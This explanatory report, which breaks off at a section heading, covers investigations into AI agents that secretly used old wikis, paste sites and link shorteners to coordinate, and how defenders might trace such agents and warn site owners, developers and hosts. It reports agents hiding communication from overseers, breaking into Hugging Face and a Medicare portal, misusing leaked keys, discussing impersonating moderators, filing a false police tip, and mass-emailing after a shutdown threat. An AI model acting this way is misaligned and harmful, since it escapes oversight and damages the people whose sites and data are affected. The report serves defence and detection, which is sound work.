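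Closing one wiki would probably have sent the agents elsewhere, since they were already using other sites. Only OpenAI could stop them everywhere. An earlier warning to OpenAI may not have helped Hugging Face, because researchers think a separate group of agents carried out the attack on it, and OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki in June, weeks before the attack.

### From one sample to other sites

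Von Arx and colleagues published the posts they had collected. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). To find sites beyond DSEWiki, he had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar traces, such as the odd names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused.

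Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It has listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity. Other investigators worked separately, and their methods had enough in common to describe as a procedure:

1. Start with a known sample. DSEWiki supplied about 17,000 posts, including deleted ones that the researchers rebuilt from the wiki's edit history.
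2. Pick out distinctive traits. Useful ones include unusual usernames, long strings of data, and obscure topics such as cancer rates in Iowa.
3. Search public pages for the same traits, especially pages that changed at about the same time.
4. Check each match against other evidence. Some sites record the network address behind an edit, and a person may have had an innocent reason to write about the same topic.
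5. Give each find a confidence level. It helps to rate separately how likely it is that an AI agent wrote the text, that the agent belonged to the known group, and that a particular company ran it.

The last step matters because most of the Swarmchasers' finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the list lacks independent confirmation. One of the better documented finds is a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). On text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a question about Iowa cancer statistics.

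The traces can also reveal a victim who doesn't run the affected site. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to get public crime figures from an FBI website. One user's key then appeared in a public log at Vanderbilt University. The key's owner needed a warning most. A counter-agent that published the log as evidence would have exposed the key to even more people.

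Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups in their Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Everyone they spoke to had found more than ten new sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Most of the lists shared a core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners (services that turn a long web address into a short one).

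The overlap between such lists can give a rough idea of how many sites everyone has missed. Suppose one group lists 18 sites, another lists 14, and 12 are on both lists. The second group has found two thirds of the first group's sites. If it also found two thirds of all the sites, there are 21 in total. This assumes that the groups searched independently, but these investigators mostly looked for relatives of the same German posts. They could all miss the same sites, so the real total could be much higher. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

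### How good the evidence is

The usernames are the most obvious clue but one of the weakest. The agents on DSEWiki used more than 3,700 names, about half of which referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and language models often misstate their own identity, as the tests with decoys showed. Some of the agents also discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators.

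Network addresses are harder to fake. About 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But Azure rents machines to many other customers, so the addresses alone don't prove that the edits came from OpenAI. The researchers also found related traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot and visits from addresses associated with the company. This evidence is more specific, though a visit could also have come from an employee investigating the posts.

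Shared wording is the best evidence that two sites hosted the same group. One agent on DSEWiki named a page "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive". If the same name appeared on another wiki in the same week, the posts would almost certainly have a common source, because two unrelated writers would hardly choose it. The match would not show which company ran the agents. That identification depends on the evidence from DSEWiki, so any mistake there would carry over to every site matched to it.

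Ars Technica notes that the researchers relied on the posts alone and had to make educated guesses, including that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI then confirmed that they were. In a 5 September statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it wrote that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but it didn't name them. Five days later, Axios reported that DSEWiki was the only site OpenAI had acknowledged. The confirmation supports the method, since the researchers had correctly identified the developer from public evidence, but it doesn't confirm each of the later finds.

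Nobody has traced most of the Swarmchasers' sites to a company. Assuming that OpenAI was responsible for all of them would be risky, because other developers' agents behave in similar ways. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, separate agents turned a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub into a message board. Most of these agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*. A warning about an unattributed site should describe the posts without naming a developer.

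Text written by an AI agent isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, is meant for AI agents, so finding thousands of them there would not mean that anything was wrong.

### Whether anyone told the site owners

By 9 September, more than 11 weeks after the activity on DSEWiki first stopped, OpenAI had apparently not contacted the people most affected. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not been in touch. The person who runs DSEWiki had spent hours cleaning up. When Reuters asked OpenAI whether it was contacting site owners, the company did not answer directly.

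Satter and Seetharaman also tried to reach the owners of several smaller sites, including the chemistry wiki and two personal websites in Poland, but none replied. Vanderbilt didn't respond either. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on most of the lists, said it was looking into the matter. Some owners may have first heard about the agents from a reporter, since neither Reuters nor Axios mentions the researchers warning them. The researchers who found the traces had no established way to notify dozens of site owners.

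The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not confirm when it had received it. Senator Richard Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every website its agents had used to coordinate and to say when it had learned of the other sites.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI had found agents turning public pages into message boards, so some wiki owners may have been among those notified. It was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of its own records, using AI systems to pick out possible cases for people to check. The search used about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. The volunteers had far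 less money, but they could start without OpenAI's cooperation.

Public reports of rogue agents can also lead site owners to search their own records, as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation found that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits that were never published and had tried to misuse a citation tool. Wikipedia allows bots only if they disclose what they are and its editors approve them, so the agents had broken a clear rule. Some agents, probably also OpenAI's, had written notes about their tasks in a shared note-taking tool, but the foundation found no sign that they had used its sites to coordinate.

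An outside search could not have found the unpublished edits. But the foundation was concerned about how much effort its investigation had taken, and warned that many sites lack the staff or money for such an investigation. The chemistry teacher, for example, probably has no security team.

### What such a search would miss

A search of public pages finds only agents that post publicly. The agents at Hugging Face did most of their planning on a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and an agent that steals data without posting anything may leave no public trace. Public traces can also be deleted. DSEWiki kept a history of deleted pages, but on a site without one, the moderator's cleanup could have destroyed the evidence.

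Some LessWrong readers suggested regular sweeps of the web. A weekly sweep for the right traces would have reached DSEWiki by 31 May, before the moderator noticed the spam and more than two weeks before the busiest period. But sweeps could overload small sites, and Wikimedia already complains about the load that bots put on its servers, so the agents doing them would have to visit slowly and obey robots.txt.

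It is hard to know what to look for before finding a first case. Wiedermann-Möller's method needs a sample of agents and finds others that resemble them, so it would miss a group with different tasks and naming habits. Asking Kimi required no sample, so that approach could discover an unfamiliar group, but only if the model guessed the right kind of site. A counter-agent would need both methods, using guesses to find a first case and shared traits to find related ones.

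Pranksters could also mislead a search. Since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases onto another wiki, perhaps to get attention or to embarrass OpenAI. Few people knew about the agents before then, so earlier posts are more reliable if the site's own records confirm their dates. For later posts, matching words prove little without evidence that is harder to fake, such as network addresses or confirmation from the developer.

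Publishing the evidence may also teach future agents where others have met and which habits gave them away. According to a LessWrong commenter, the researchers' website refused requests from Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The commenter objected that the block made it harder to discuss the findings with an AI model, and it could also hinder a defender's search agent. Nor could the block guarantee that the posts stayed out of future training data, because Willison had already turned them into a database that anyone could download. Keeping the posts secret would have protected the search method for longer, but Wiedermann-Möller could not have used them to find more sites within hours.

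## Getting a warning to someone who can act

The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents to old wikis found dozens of affected sites but had no established way to tell the owners. A counter-agent would have this problem almost every time it found a rogue agent. It can warn the administrator of the affected site, the company whose machine the rogue agent runs on, or the AI developer. Relatively few companies develop agents or rent out machines for them, so the counter-agent's operators can collect their contacts in advance. But there are millions of administrators, and a domain name or network address may be the only clue to who they are.

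### Ways to find a contact

Anyone who registers a domain name has to give contact details to the company that sells it. The public can look up part of this record through a system called WHOIS or its replacement, RDAP, but the records are often incomplete. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), a large experiment in warning website owners, looked up sites that ran WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and found no email address for 19% of them. Other records name only the seller or a service that hides the owner's identity. This became much more common after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, although sellers usually still offer a web form or a forwarding address.

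Automatic lookups also carry a risk. ICANN (2025), which coordinates the internet's domain names, warned that people had registered the expired domains of old WHOIS servers and set up rogue servers on them. These servers could send back malicious data and take control of computers whose lookup software had a known flaw.

Separate records for network addresses list a mailbox for abuse reports. The mailbox belongs to whoever runs the network, usually a hosting company or an internet provider, so it is a better route to the host of an attacking agent than to the administrator of a small site.

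A sender can also guess an address, since organisations by convention have mailboxes with standard names, such as "security@" or "abuse@" followed by the domain. For *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote to four such addresses at more than 20,000 sites. In the first round, 85% of the messages to "security@" bounced, compared with 62% of those to "info@".

Site owners can prevent this guesswork with security.txt, a file at a standard location on the site that gives a contact for security reports and the date this information expires. It became a published standard in 2022, after these experiments. A counter-agent should look for it first, because the owner has chosen the contact. But the file exists only if someone thought to create it, which is unlikely on a neglected wiki. An intruder who controls the site could also change the contact.

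If the owner can't be reached, a national computer emergency response team, or CERT, may pass the warning on. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that reports security problems to network defenders for free, serves 201 national teams covering 175 countries and territories. These teams vary greatly in what they do with a stranger's report. In the 2016 experiment, 18 of 20 national teams reacted to the researchers' email, but 10 of them never opened a report on any affected site. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) asked the American team, US-CERT, to distribute warnings to teams abroad, but the operators concerned fixed their machines no faster than operators who got no warning.

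A hosting company is well placed to act on a warning because it knows who its customer is and can switch off a machine, but it may ignore the warning or overreact. The five largest hosts in the 2016 experiment, which were responsible for 2,082 of the vulnerable sites, didn't open a single report. Stock and colleagues cite a similar test by Canali and colleagues, in which 20 hosting companies ignored 64% of complaints about sites that spread malicious software. Another host threatened to sue the university that had sent the 2016 warnings. Some told their customers that they would take the sites offline unless the owners fixed them quickly, so a warning to the host can harm the victim.

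### Experiments with real warnings

The best evidence on whether warnings work comes from experiments in which researchers warned some administrators about a security flaw before others. An early one followed the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw was announced, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the abuse mailboxes for servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided these contacts into two halves and emailed the second half nine days after the first, using it as a control group in the meantime.

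"The Matter of Heartbleed" reports that 39.5% of the contacts warned about vulnerable servers had fixed at least one after eight days, compared with 26.8% of a control group that had not yet been warned. Of the first 2,308 contacts warned, only 59 replied in person, and 258 messages came back as undeliverable. Contacts who never replied still fixed their servers more often than the control group did, so an agent that sends warnings shouldn't assume that an unanswered one has failed.

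Heartbleed was in the news worldwide, which may have made the warnings easier to believe. Li and colleagues warned network operators about three less famous problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that did not cover the newer IPv6 address system, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. The researchers randomly varied who received the warning and how detailed it was.

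A detailed email sent directly to the network's abuse contact worked best. Within two days, 9.8% of contacts who got such an email about a faulty firewall had fixed at least one machine, compared with 3.1% when the warning went through a national team. After two weeks, contacts who got direct, detailed emails had fixed at least one machine at 2.4 times the comparison group's rate for firewalls and three times the rate for control systems. The firewall comparison is less reliable because it used operators' behaviour before the warnings, not a separate group that got no warning. No version of the warning got more than 18% of contacts to act, and repeating a warning made no difference. Warnings about the amplifying servers had no measurable effect.

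The other two experiments focused on website owners. *Hey, You Have a Problem* randomly divided 44,790 vulnerable sites into five groups and warned four of them, each by a different route: standard mailboxes, the domain's registered contact, the hosting company, or response teams. Most of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress and only needed an update, but 925 popular sites had flaws in their scripts that someone had to repair by hand.

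Stock and colleagues' 2018 experiment compared six kinds of email with a control group over six weeks. Some of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress. Others had exposed the working folder of Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, and an attacker might find passwords in that folder. The table combines all the warned groups in each experiment. Its last column shows how many warnings it took to produce one fix that would not otherwise have happened.

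| Problem | Experiment | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Warnings per extra fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Durumeric and colleagues | 39.5% | 26.8% | 8 |
| Outdated WordPress | *Hey, You Have a Problem* | 25.8% | 23.3% | 40 |
| Flawed scripts | *Hey, You Have a Problem* | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10 |
| Outdated WordPress | Stock and colleagues | 16.5% | 14.2% | 43 |
| Exposed Git folder | Stock and colleagues | 24.1% | 13.0% | 9 |

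The rows aren't fully comparable, because the experiments ran for different lengths of time and the Heartbleed figures count network contacts that fixed at least one server. But warnings clearly had much less effect on WordPress sites. Many of these sites update automatically, and those that don't may have no one maintaining them. The owners of Git sites probably had more technical skill. The old wikis where OpenAI's agents met are more like the neglected WordPress sites, so most warnings a counter-agent sends to such places will probably achieve nothing.

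All these warnings were about flaws that an attacker might use one day. A rogue agent is already active, which may make an administrator more willing to act. The closest comparison is an experiment by Vasek and Moore, also cited by Stock and colleagues, on websites that were spreading malicious software. After a detailed report, 62% of the sites were cleaned up, compared with 45% without a warning.

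### Where warnings get lost

Stock and colleagues sent one version of their email to 1,548 sites with exposed Git folders. It included an image that loaded from their own server, so they could see when someone opened the message. At least 490 site owners opened it, 129 of those read the full report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem.

Spam filters were probably one reason. The image loaded for only about 10% of the sites that used Google's mail service, compared with 37% of those that used neither Google's nor Microsoft's. A counter-agent that emailed thousands of strangers about break-ins would send the same kind of traffic as a spammer, so filters would probably treat it as one.

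The team also tried letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and email addresses picked by hand from the sites. Contacting 364 sites that had not reacted before took about 60 hours. Among the Git sites, letters and calls did best, with 12 of 50 owners reading the report, though the numbers are small. Nobody read it as a result of the 91 messages to hand-picked email addresses. Calling may be worth the time when a hospital is at risk, but not for every wiki.

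AI has since made it much cheaper for both scammers and defenders to write personal letters and make phone calls. None of these experiments tested AI-written warnings, so it isn't known whether better writing would offset the extra suspicion.

Warnings seem to work better through a service the site owner already uses than through a new channel. Stock and colleagues cite a study of Search Console, a Google service that shows registered site owners how their pages appear in search results. About 80% of owners took action when Google warned them through the service that their site had been hijacked. The channel doesn't fully explain this rate, because people who register for such a service are probably more attentive than average. But millions of site owners have similar accounts with network providers such as Cloudflare, so an outside counter-agent could give its findings to those providers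 instead of writing to each owner.

### Quarantine

An internet provider can make a warning almost impossible to overlook by quarantining the customer's connection. Quarantine redirects the customer to a page that explains the problem and blocks most of the internet until the customer deals with it. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) tested this on 220 customers whose internet-connected devices, such as cameras, were infected with Mirai, a program that takes over devices to attack other targets. Part of the study randomly assigned customers to quarantine, an email or a control group that was not notified at first. Quarantine with a notice cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, whereas email alone had no observable effect.

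Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 customers of an internet provider who had servers that could amplify attacks. The problem disappeared for 87% of those in quarantine and 76% of those who got only an email. It also disappeared for more than half of those who got no warning, partly because many of the servers were online only briefly. Quarantined customers could end the quarantine themselves at any time, so the high rate doesn't seem to depend on forcing them to comply.

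These results are a reason to warn whoever can interrupt the agent. A cloud company can suspend the agent's machine, and an AI developer can suspend its account. Quarantining the victim's website, by contrast, would shut out its visitors along with the agent. Intermediaries can sometimes do more than thousands of administrators. In another case that Stock and colleagues describe, Kührer and colleagues warned operators about 9 million servers that attackers could use to amplify traffic, and large internet carriers began filtering the dangerous requests. Within seven weeks, attackers could no longer use 90% of the servers, although the filtering makes it hard to tell how many the operators had fixed.

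### What to put in the message

A useful warning contains evidence that the recipient can check, the affected system, the time, one next step and a named sender. An invented warning to the owner of an old wiki might read:

> Your wiki at wiki.example received 340 edits between 02:00 and 05:00 UTC on 3 June. It usually gets about two a year. You can see the edits on your Recent Changes page. The page names and timing suggest that AI agents made them. You can stop further edits by turning off editing for visitors without an account. I am Anna Berg, of the network security group at Example University, and you can reach me through the university's switchboard.

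The owner can confirm the main claim on the wiki without having to believe anything about Anna Berg. The message separates the number of edits, which the owner can see, from the inference that AI agents made them. It doesn't name a developer, because page names alone wouldn't justify that.

The exact time of the bot's activity matters most when the warning goes to a developer or a cloud company, which may have to find one session among millions. An administrator can also use it to identify which part of the log to save before the server deletes it.

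A warning should put the most urgent step first and leave the rest for a later message. Part of the evidence for this comes from the Heartbleed bug. Administrators had to repair the software and then replace the certificate that proved the site's identity, since an attacker might have stolen its key. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% repaired the software within a month, but only 10% replaced the certificate. Of those that replaced it, 14% reused the same key, so the replacement gave no protection. Some administrators may have kept the old certificate because they judged replacing it unnecessary.

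Evidence on whether the sender matters is mixed. In Stock and colleagues' survey, 14 respondents said they didn't know or trust the sender, and one American had never heard of Saarland University. An earlier experiment by Cetin and colleagues found no clear effect of the sender's reputation, but it covered only 480 contacts. Maass, Stöver and colleagues ran a larger test on sites with a data protection problem (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2021). Of the owners who were sent a letter by legal researchers presenting the problem as a breach of the law, 76% fixed it, compared with 34% of those who were sent an email about privacy by computer scientists and 9% of the control group. The two messages differed in sender, medium and wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sender's name contributed.

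Several people in Stock and colleagues' survey said that a link to an outside site in a warning made them suspect phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving away passwords or opening a malicious file. Yet when the 2016 team put all the technical details in the email and left out the link, fewer owners fixed their sites. A sensible compromise is to include enough evidence in the email for the owner to act and make any link optional.

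### Why anyone should believe it

An administrator who receives an unexpected message about an AI break-in has good reason to be suspicious. Respondents to Stock and colleagues' survey described people who demanded payment for reporting flaws, and "security alerts" that turned out to be sales pitches. Even specialists can mistake an honest message for a dishonest one. In April 2026, Weitong Li of Virginia Tech posted a *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements* (2026) to a mailing list for network operators. Jamie Null (2026), an operator on the list, found it "a little suspect". The survey used Google Forms and included no supervisor's name, ethics approval number or contact details.

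A digital signature doesn't solve this problem. Stock and colleagues added a valid signature to one version of their email and left the text otherwise identical. Among the Git sites, 22.5% of those that received the signed version fixed the reported problem, compared with 25.8% of those that received the plain version. A signature can show that a message came from a certain university, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust that university. A warning that a machine can verify would need to include proof that the reported event happened.

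AI agents have already started writing to strangers about security. On 2 September 2026, Schneier published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender of one, which called itself Tenner, wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. CAPTCHAs, distrust of its network address and rules about new accounts had stopped it, but identity checks never had. It complained that sites treated it no better for admitting that it was an AI. It had set up its own mail server, and six of the seven messages sent from there were accepted.

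The other agent had read the sign-up questions on servers running Lemmy, a program for discussion forums. It reported that 8 of the 257 servers that required an application included instructions meant to expose bots. On one server, these instructions were invisible to people, and the agent withheld that server's name because revealing it would have made the trap useless.

Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent". A commenter wondered whether a person had staged them, and Schneier agreed that this was possible, though both emails sounded like AI writing. If the emails are genuine, they show that an agent can easily find a well-known expert and get an email delivered. Choosing the right recipient is harder. Schneier doesn't run any of the sites the agents described, so he could publicise their findings but couldn't fix anything. The second email would have been more useful to Lemmy's developers.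 Its sender offered to share its method and data for checking.

If thousands of agents start sending warnings, administrators will probably filter them all out, including the real ones. One commenter on Schneier's post described an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which an agent running a mug business emailed about 200 recipients after being threatened with shutdown. A counter-agent should therefore write rarely, combine related findings into one message, and have a person who is responsible for what it sends. It should also say that it is automated. Hiding this might get more messages read at first, but recipients would have less reason to trust the sender once they found out.

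An automated report can also be false. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website rightly marked the tip as spam. A counter-agent that invented an intrusion would make the same kind of mistake. Administrators are safest if they believe only the parts of a warning that the site's own records confirm, and contact the sender through an independently found address before doing anything drastic.

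### What developers owe the sites their agents reach

Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip and report it to the Philadelphia police, who called the delay "unacceptable". In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

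Both companies could easily have found someone to contact, since the police website existed to receive messages and Australia has a national cyber security agency. In such cases, a developer can be late to give a warning because it didn't notice what its agent had done, or because it noticed and didn't pass the information on. A legal deadline helps only with the second problem. The EU's data protection law, for example, normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator, counted from when the organisation becomes aware of it. To notice sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents while they run and keep records that it can search quickly.

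Developers should tell a site whenever one of their agents has changed something, submitted something false or entered a restricted area without permission. They have records of what the agent did, and the site may have no other way to find out that an AI was responsible. In the Philadelphia case, a useful notice could have been two sentences long, giving the exact time of the tip and stating that an AI had made it up. Without such a notice, a detective could have wasted days on the tip, or an innocent person could have come under suspicion.

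If developers notified a site about every page an agent opened against the site's rules, the important notices would get lost. Early notices can also be wrong, and a company's lawyers may want to wait until an investigation is complete. But a developer can send a short notice first and correct it later, and it would expect the same prompt notice from a cloud company that had a break-in. Until the site is told, it may not know to save its logs, change its passwords or check what else the agent touched.

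Developers also need to be easy to warn. An administrator who finds one of their agents misbehaving should be able to send the time, the address and the relevant log lines to a monitored mailbox and get an answer from someone who can stop the agent.

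## Warnings that machines can check and share

An administrator who checks every warning by hand may act too late. In November 2026 the FBI warned of a tool that attackers were using to automate break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* reports that in some cases they had gained privileged access less than three hours after targeting an organisation. Software could act on a warning within seconds, but then people could use false warnings as attacks. For example, a company could report a competitor's shopping assistant as a rogue agent, and thousands of shops might block it before anyone had read the report.

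Computer scientists faced the same problem with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without any action by a user. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a defence, developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, that relies on self-certifying alerts. These are machine-readable warnings that contain what the recipient needs to check them without trusting the sender.

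### How Vigilante works

Vigilante runs on the machines that a worm would try to infect. A few of them act as detectors and watch a program's every instruction. This slows the program down, so a detector can watch a spare copy that nobody uses, which makes it a honeypot. An alert then goes through five steps:

1. The detector marks all data from the network as "dirty", along with anything the program computes from it. It reports an infection attempt if the program is about to run dirty data as code, jump to an address taken from dirty data, or pass dirty data to a sensitive function, such as one that starts other programs.
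2. The detector writes an alert. This names the vulnerable program and the type of attack, and includes the message that carried the attack. It also gives the position in the message where the attacker put the harmful code or address. The alert for Slammer was only 457 bytes long.
3. The recipient tests the alert on a copy of its own program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can seal off and throw away. For an attack like Slammer's, it replaces the worm's address with that of a harmless test function, then sends the message to the copy. If the test function runs, the program is vulnerable.
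4. The recipient replays the attack and records every condition that the message had to meet to reach the flaw. These conditions become a filter, which drops matching messages before the program receives them. For Slammer, the first byte had to be 4 and the following bytes, up to a certain position, could not be zero.
5. The recipient passes the alert to its neighbours in the network, which test it in turn.

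Detectors sometimes produce false alerts because legitimate programs can use network data in ways that look dangerous. These alerts fail the test in step 3, as do alerts faked deliberately. A successful test proves that the recipient's program has the flaw, which is reason enough to install the filter, even though it doesn't prove that a worm is spreading.

The filter also blocks altered versions of the worm that reach the flaw in the same way. To catch more altered versions, Vigilante adds a broader filter that might match some harmless messages. If a message matches only the broader filter, the machine examines it more closely before deciding whether to drop it.

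Costa and colleagues tested the system on three real worms. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | CodeRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack and writing the alert | 18 | 206 | 2,667 |
| Testing the alert | 10 | 18 | 75 |
| Making the filters | 24 | 273 | 3,402 |

They then simulated outbreaks among 500,000 machines, starting with ten infected ones. When one in a thousand susceptible machines was a detector, each worm infected less than 5% of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines flooded their neighbours with fake alerts.

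One detector per thousand susceptible machines is enough because a worm that picks targets at random soon reaches a detector. On average, it infects about a thousand other machines first, or 1.3% of the 75,000 that Slammer could infect. The alert then reaches almost every vulnerable machine in about 2.5 seconds, while Slammer needed 8.5 seconds to double its infections.

The largest real network in the experiments had only five machines, so the evidence for containing a whole outbreak comes from simulation. Containment worked less well when testing an alert took a full second, when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 machines were infected at the start. The test can also fail for a real attack, such as one that depends on the exact timing of events inside the program. Vigilante then misses the attack but doesn't block anything harmless, which is the kind of error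 its designers preferred. In a longer 2008 version of the paper, Costa and colleagues argue that automatic containment will not be widely adopted unless its false positive rate is negligible.

Recipients of a Vigilante alert don't have to trust its sender, but the system still depends on a trusted central authority to control who may join the network that distributes alerts. Every machine in that network must have a certificate from the authority, so that one attacker can't pose as thousands of members.

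### What a recipient can test about an agent

Some attacks by AI agents exploit a flaw that others can test for. In the Australian gym case, an alert could have included a test for other gyms with the same booking software. Each gym would create two test members on a copy of its system, make a booking as one, and try to cancel it as the other. If the cancellation worked, the gym would know it had the flaw without having to trust whoever sent the alert.

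However, readers can also learn from such an alert how to exploit the flaw. That mattered little with Slammer, because it was already attacking every machine it could reach. But an agent may have found a flaw that nobody else knows about, so the alert should go to the software's maker first.

A filter made from one attack may also be less useful against agents than against worms. Every copy of a worm attacks in the same way, so a single patch or shared description can stop them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that agents can instead adapt at each step.

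The claim that a visitor is a rogue agent is much harder to test. Replaying the visitor's request on a copy of the site would show whether the site accepts it, but not whether the agent had permission. A warning needs separate evidence that the agent lacked permission, and software can check some of it.

A honeytoken comes closest to a self-certifying alert, which the recipient can verify without trusting the sender. Suppose a company stores a long, random fake password in a private file, and a cloud provider later sees someone try it. The provider sends the password back to the company, whose software checks it against a list of planted passwords. Nobody could have guessed the password, so the company knows that someone has read the file, though not whether the thief was an AI agent.

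If an agent signs its requests, a site can forward a request as evidence that it was signed with the operator's key, because the site could not have forged the signature. But if the signature covers only the site's name, it proves little about what the agent did there.

A site can also sign its own logs. The signature shows who vouches for them and reveals later changes, but a dishonest site can sign an invented log. A log is more convincing if the recipient can compare it with independent records. For example, a cloud company can check whether one of its machines contacted the site at the stated time.

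Matching reports from several sites are harder to assess. If three sites each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless visitors, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three flag a particular harmless visitor is one in a billion. But a popular shopping agent might visit 1,000 such sites, and the chance that at least three of them wrongly flag it is about 8%. An exchange therefore needs to know how many sites saw the agent and did not flag it. The errors also may not be independent, since many sites buy the same detection software.

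### A standard for alerts about agents

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a common standard for alerts about attacks by AI agents. AI companies already publish such alerts, but not in a consistent form. In its report on the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic named the product the attackers used, Claude Code, but not the model version. It also didn't explain how it had measured AI's share of the work, which it put at 80–90%. Anthropic published the report about two months after detecting the campaign, and OpenAI publishes its reports only every few months.

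Under the proposed standard, an alert would describe the agents and state the affected systems, the likely impact, how serious the attack is and what defenders can do. The table shows some of the fields, filled in for the attack on Hugging Face with what investigators later established.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | An internal OpenAI research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
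| Organisation of the agents | About 700 agents, coordinating through a shared message board |
| Degree of automation | No person ordered the attack |
| Behaviour | Used stolen credentials and searched for material about cybersecurity tests |
| Next step for recipients | Revoke exposed credentials |

Hugging Face could have filled in only the last two rows when it discovered the attack. OpenAI had the records for the rest, which is why Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI developers and the companies that run agents' infrastructure to send most alerts. The alerts would be public and readable by both people and software. Senders would also directly contact the victims and anyone able to stop the attack.

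The standard would rank clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Network addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files would rank lowest, because an attacker can replace them quickly. The attacker's methods and tools would rank highest, and it can't reach its goal without some of those methods.

In this ranking, the clues that stay useful longest are often the least safe for recipients to act on without human review. Software can check an address against a list and get a definite answer, but it has to interpret behaviour to decide whether a visitor is using a certain method.

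Mittelsteadt and colleagues want industry groups to write the first version of the standard because they can move quickly. They favour the Agentic AI Foundation, which already maintains a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. An independent body could take over later. They acknowledge that companies may ignore the standard or adopt it unevenly. A company that follows it has to publish details of how people misused its product or how its own agents misbehaved, while a competitor that stays silent avoids the embarrassment.

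### An exchange for signals about agents

A public alert works only after someone has recognised an attack. The second proposal, an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), is meant to find attacks that no single company can recognise. AI developers and cloud companies around the world would report signs of hostile agents to ACE, which would look for connections between the reports. It would then warn the companies and security teams concerned, and could later help members shut the agents down together.

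In the attack on the Mexican government, for example, an exchange might have revealed that suspicious accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking about the same government systems. An exchange would have less information if an attacker ran a downloaded model on private hardware, though cloud companies might still notice one running on rented machines.

The model for the ACE is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share signs of fraud, such as the addresses of scam websites. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that it has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and that about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft take part.

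This is good evidence that large competitors will pool information, but weaker evidence that pooling stops fraud, because the figures don't show how many signals were wrong or how many scams members prevented. Fraud signals are also easier to check than warnings about rogue AI agents. Anyone can open a suspected scam page, but an outsider can't easily check what an agent did inside someone else's system.

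CRISP, a programme that covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, comes closer to the speed an ACE would need. Devices on electricity companies' networks automatically send data about network activity to a central team in near-real time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting similar devices where AI companies receive requests from customers' software. This would be more intrusive, because the AI companies would be monitoring their customers for attacks on others, rather than looking for attacks on themselves as electricity companies do.

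### Objections to sharing

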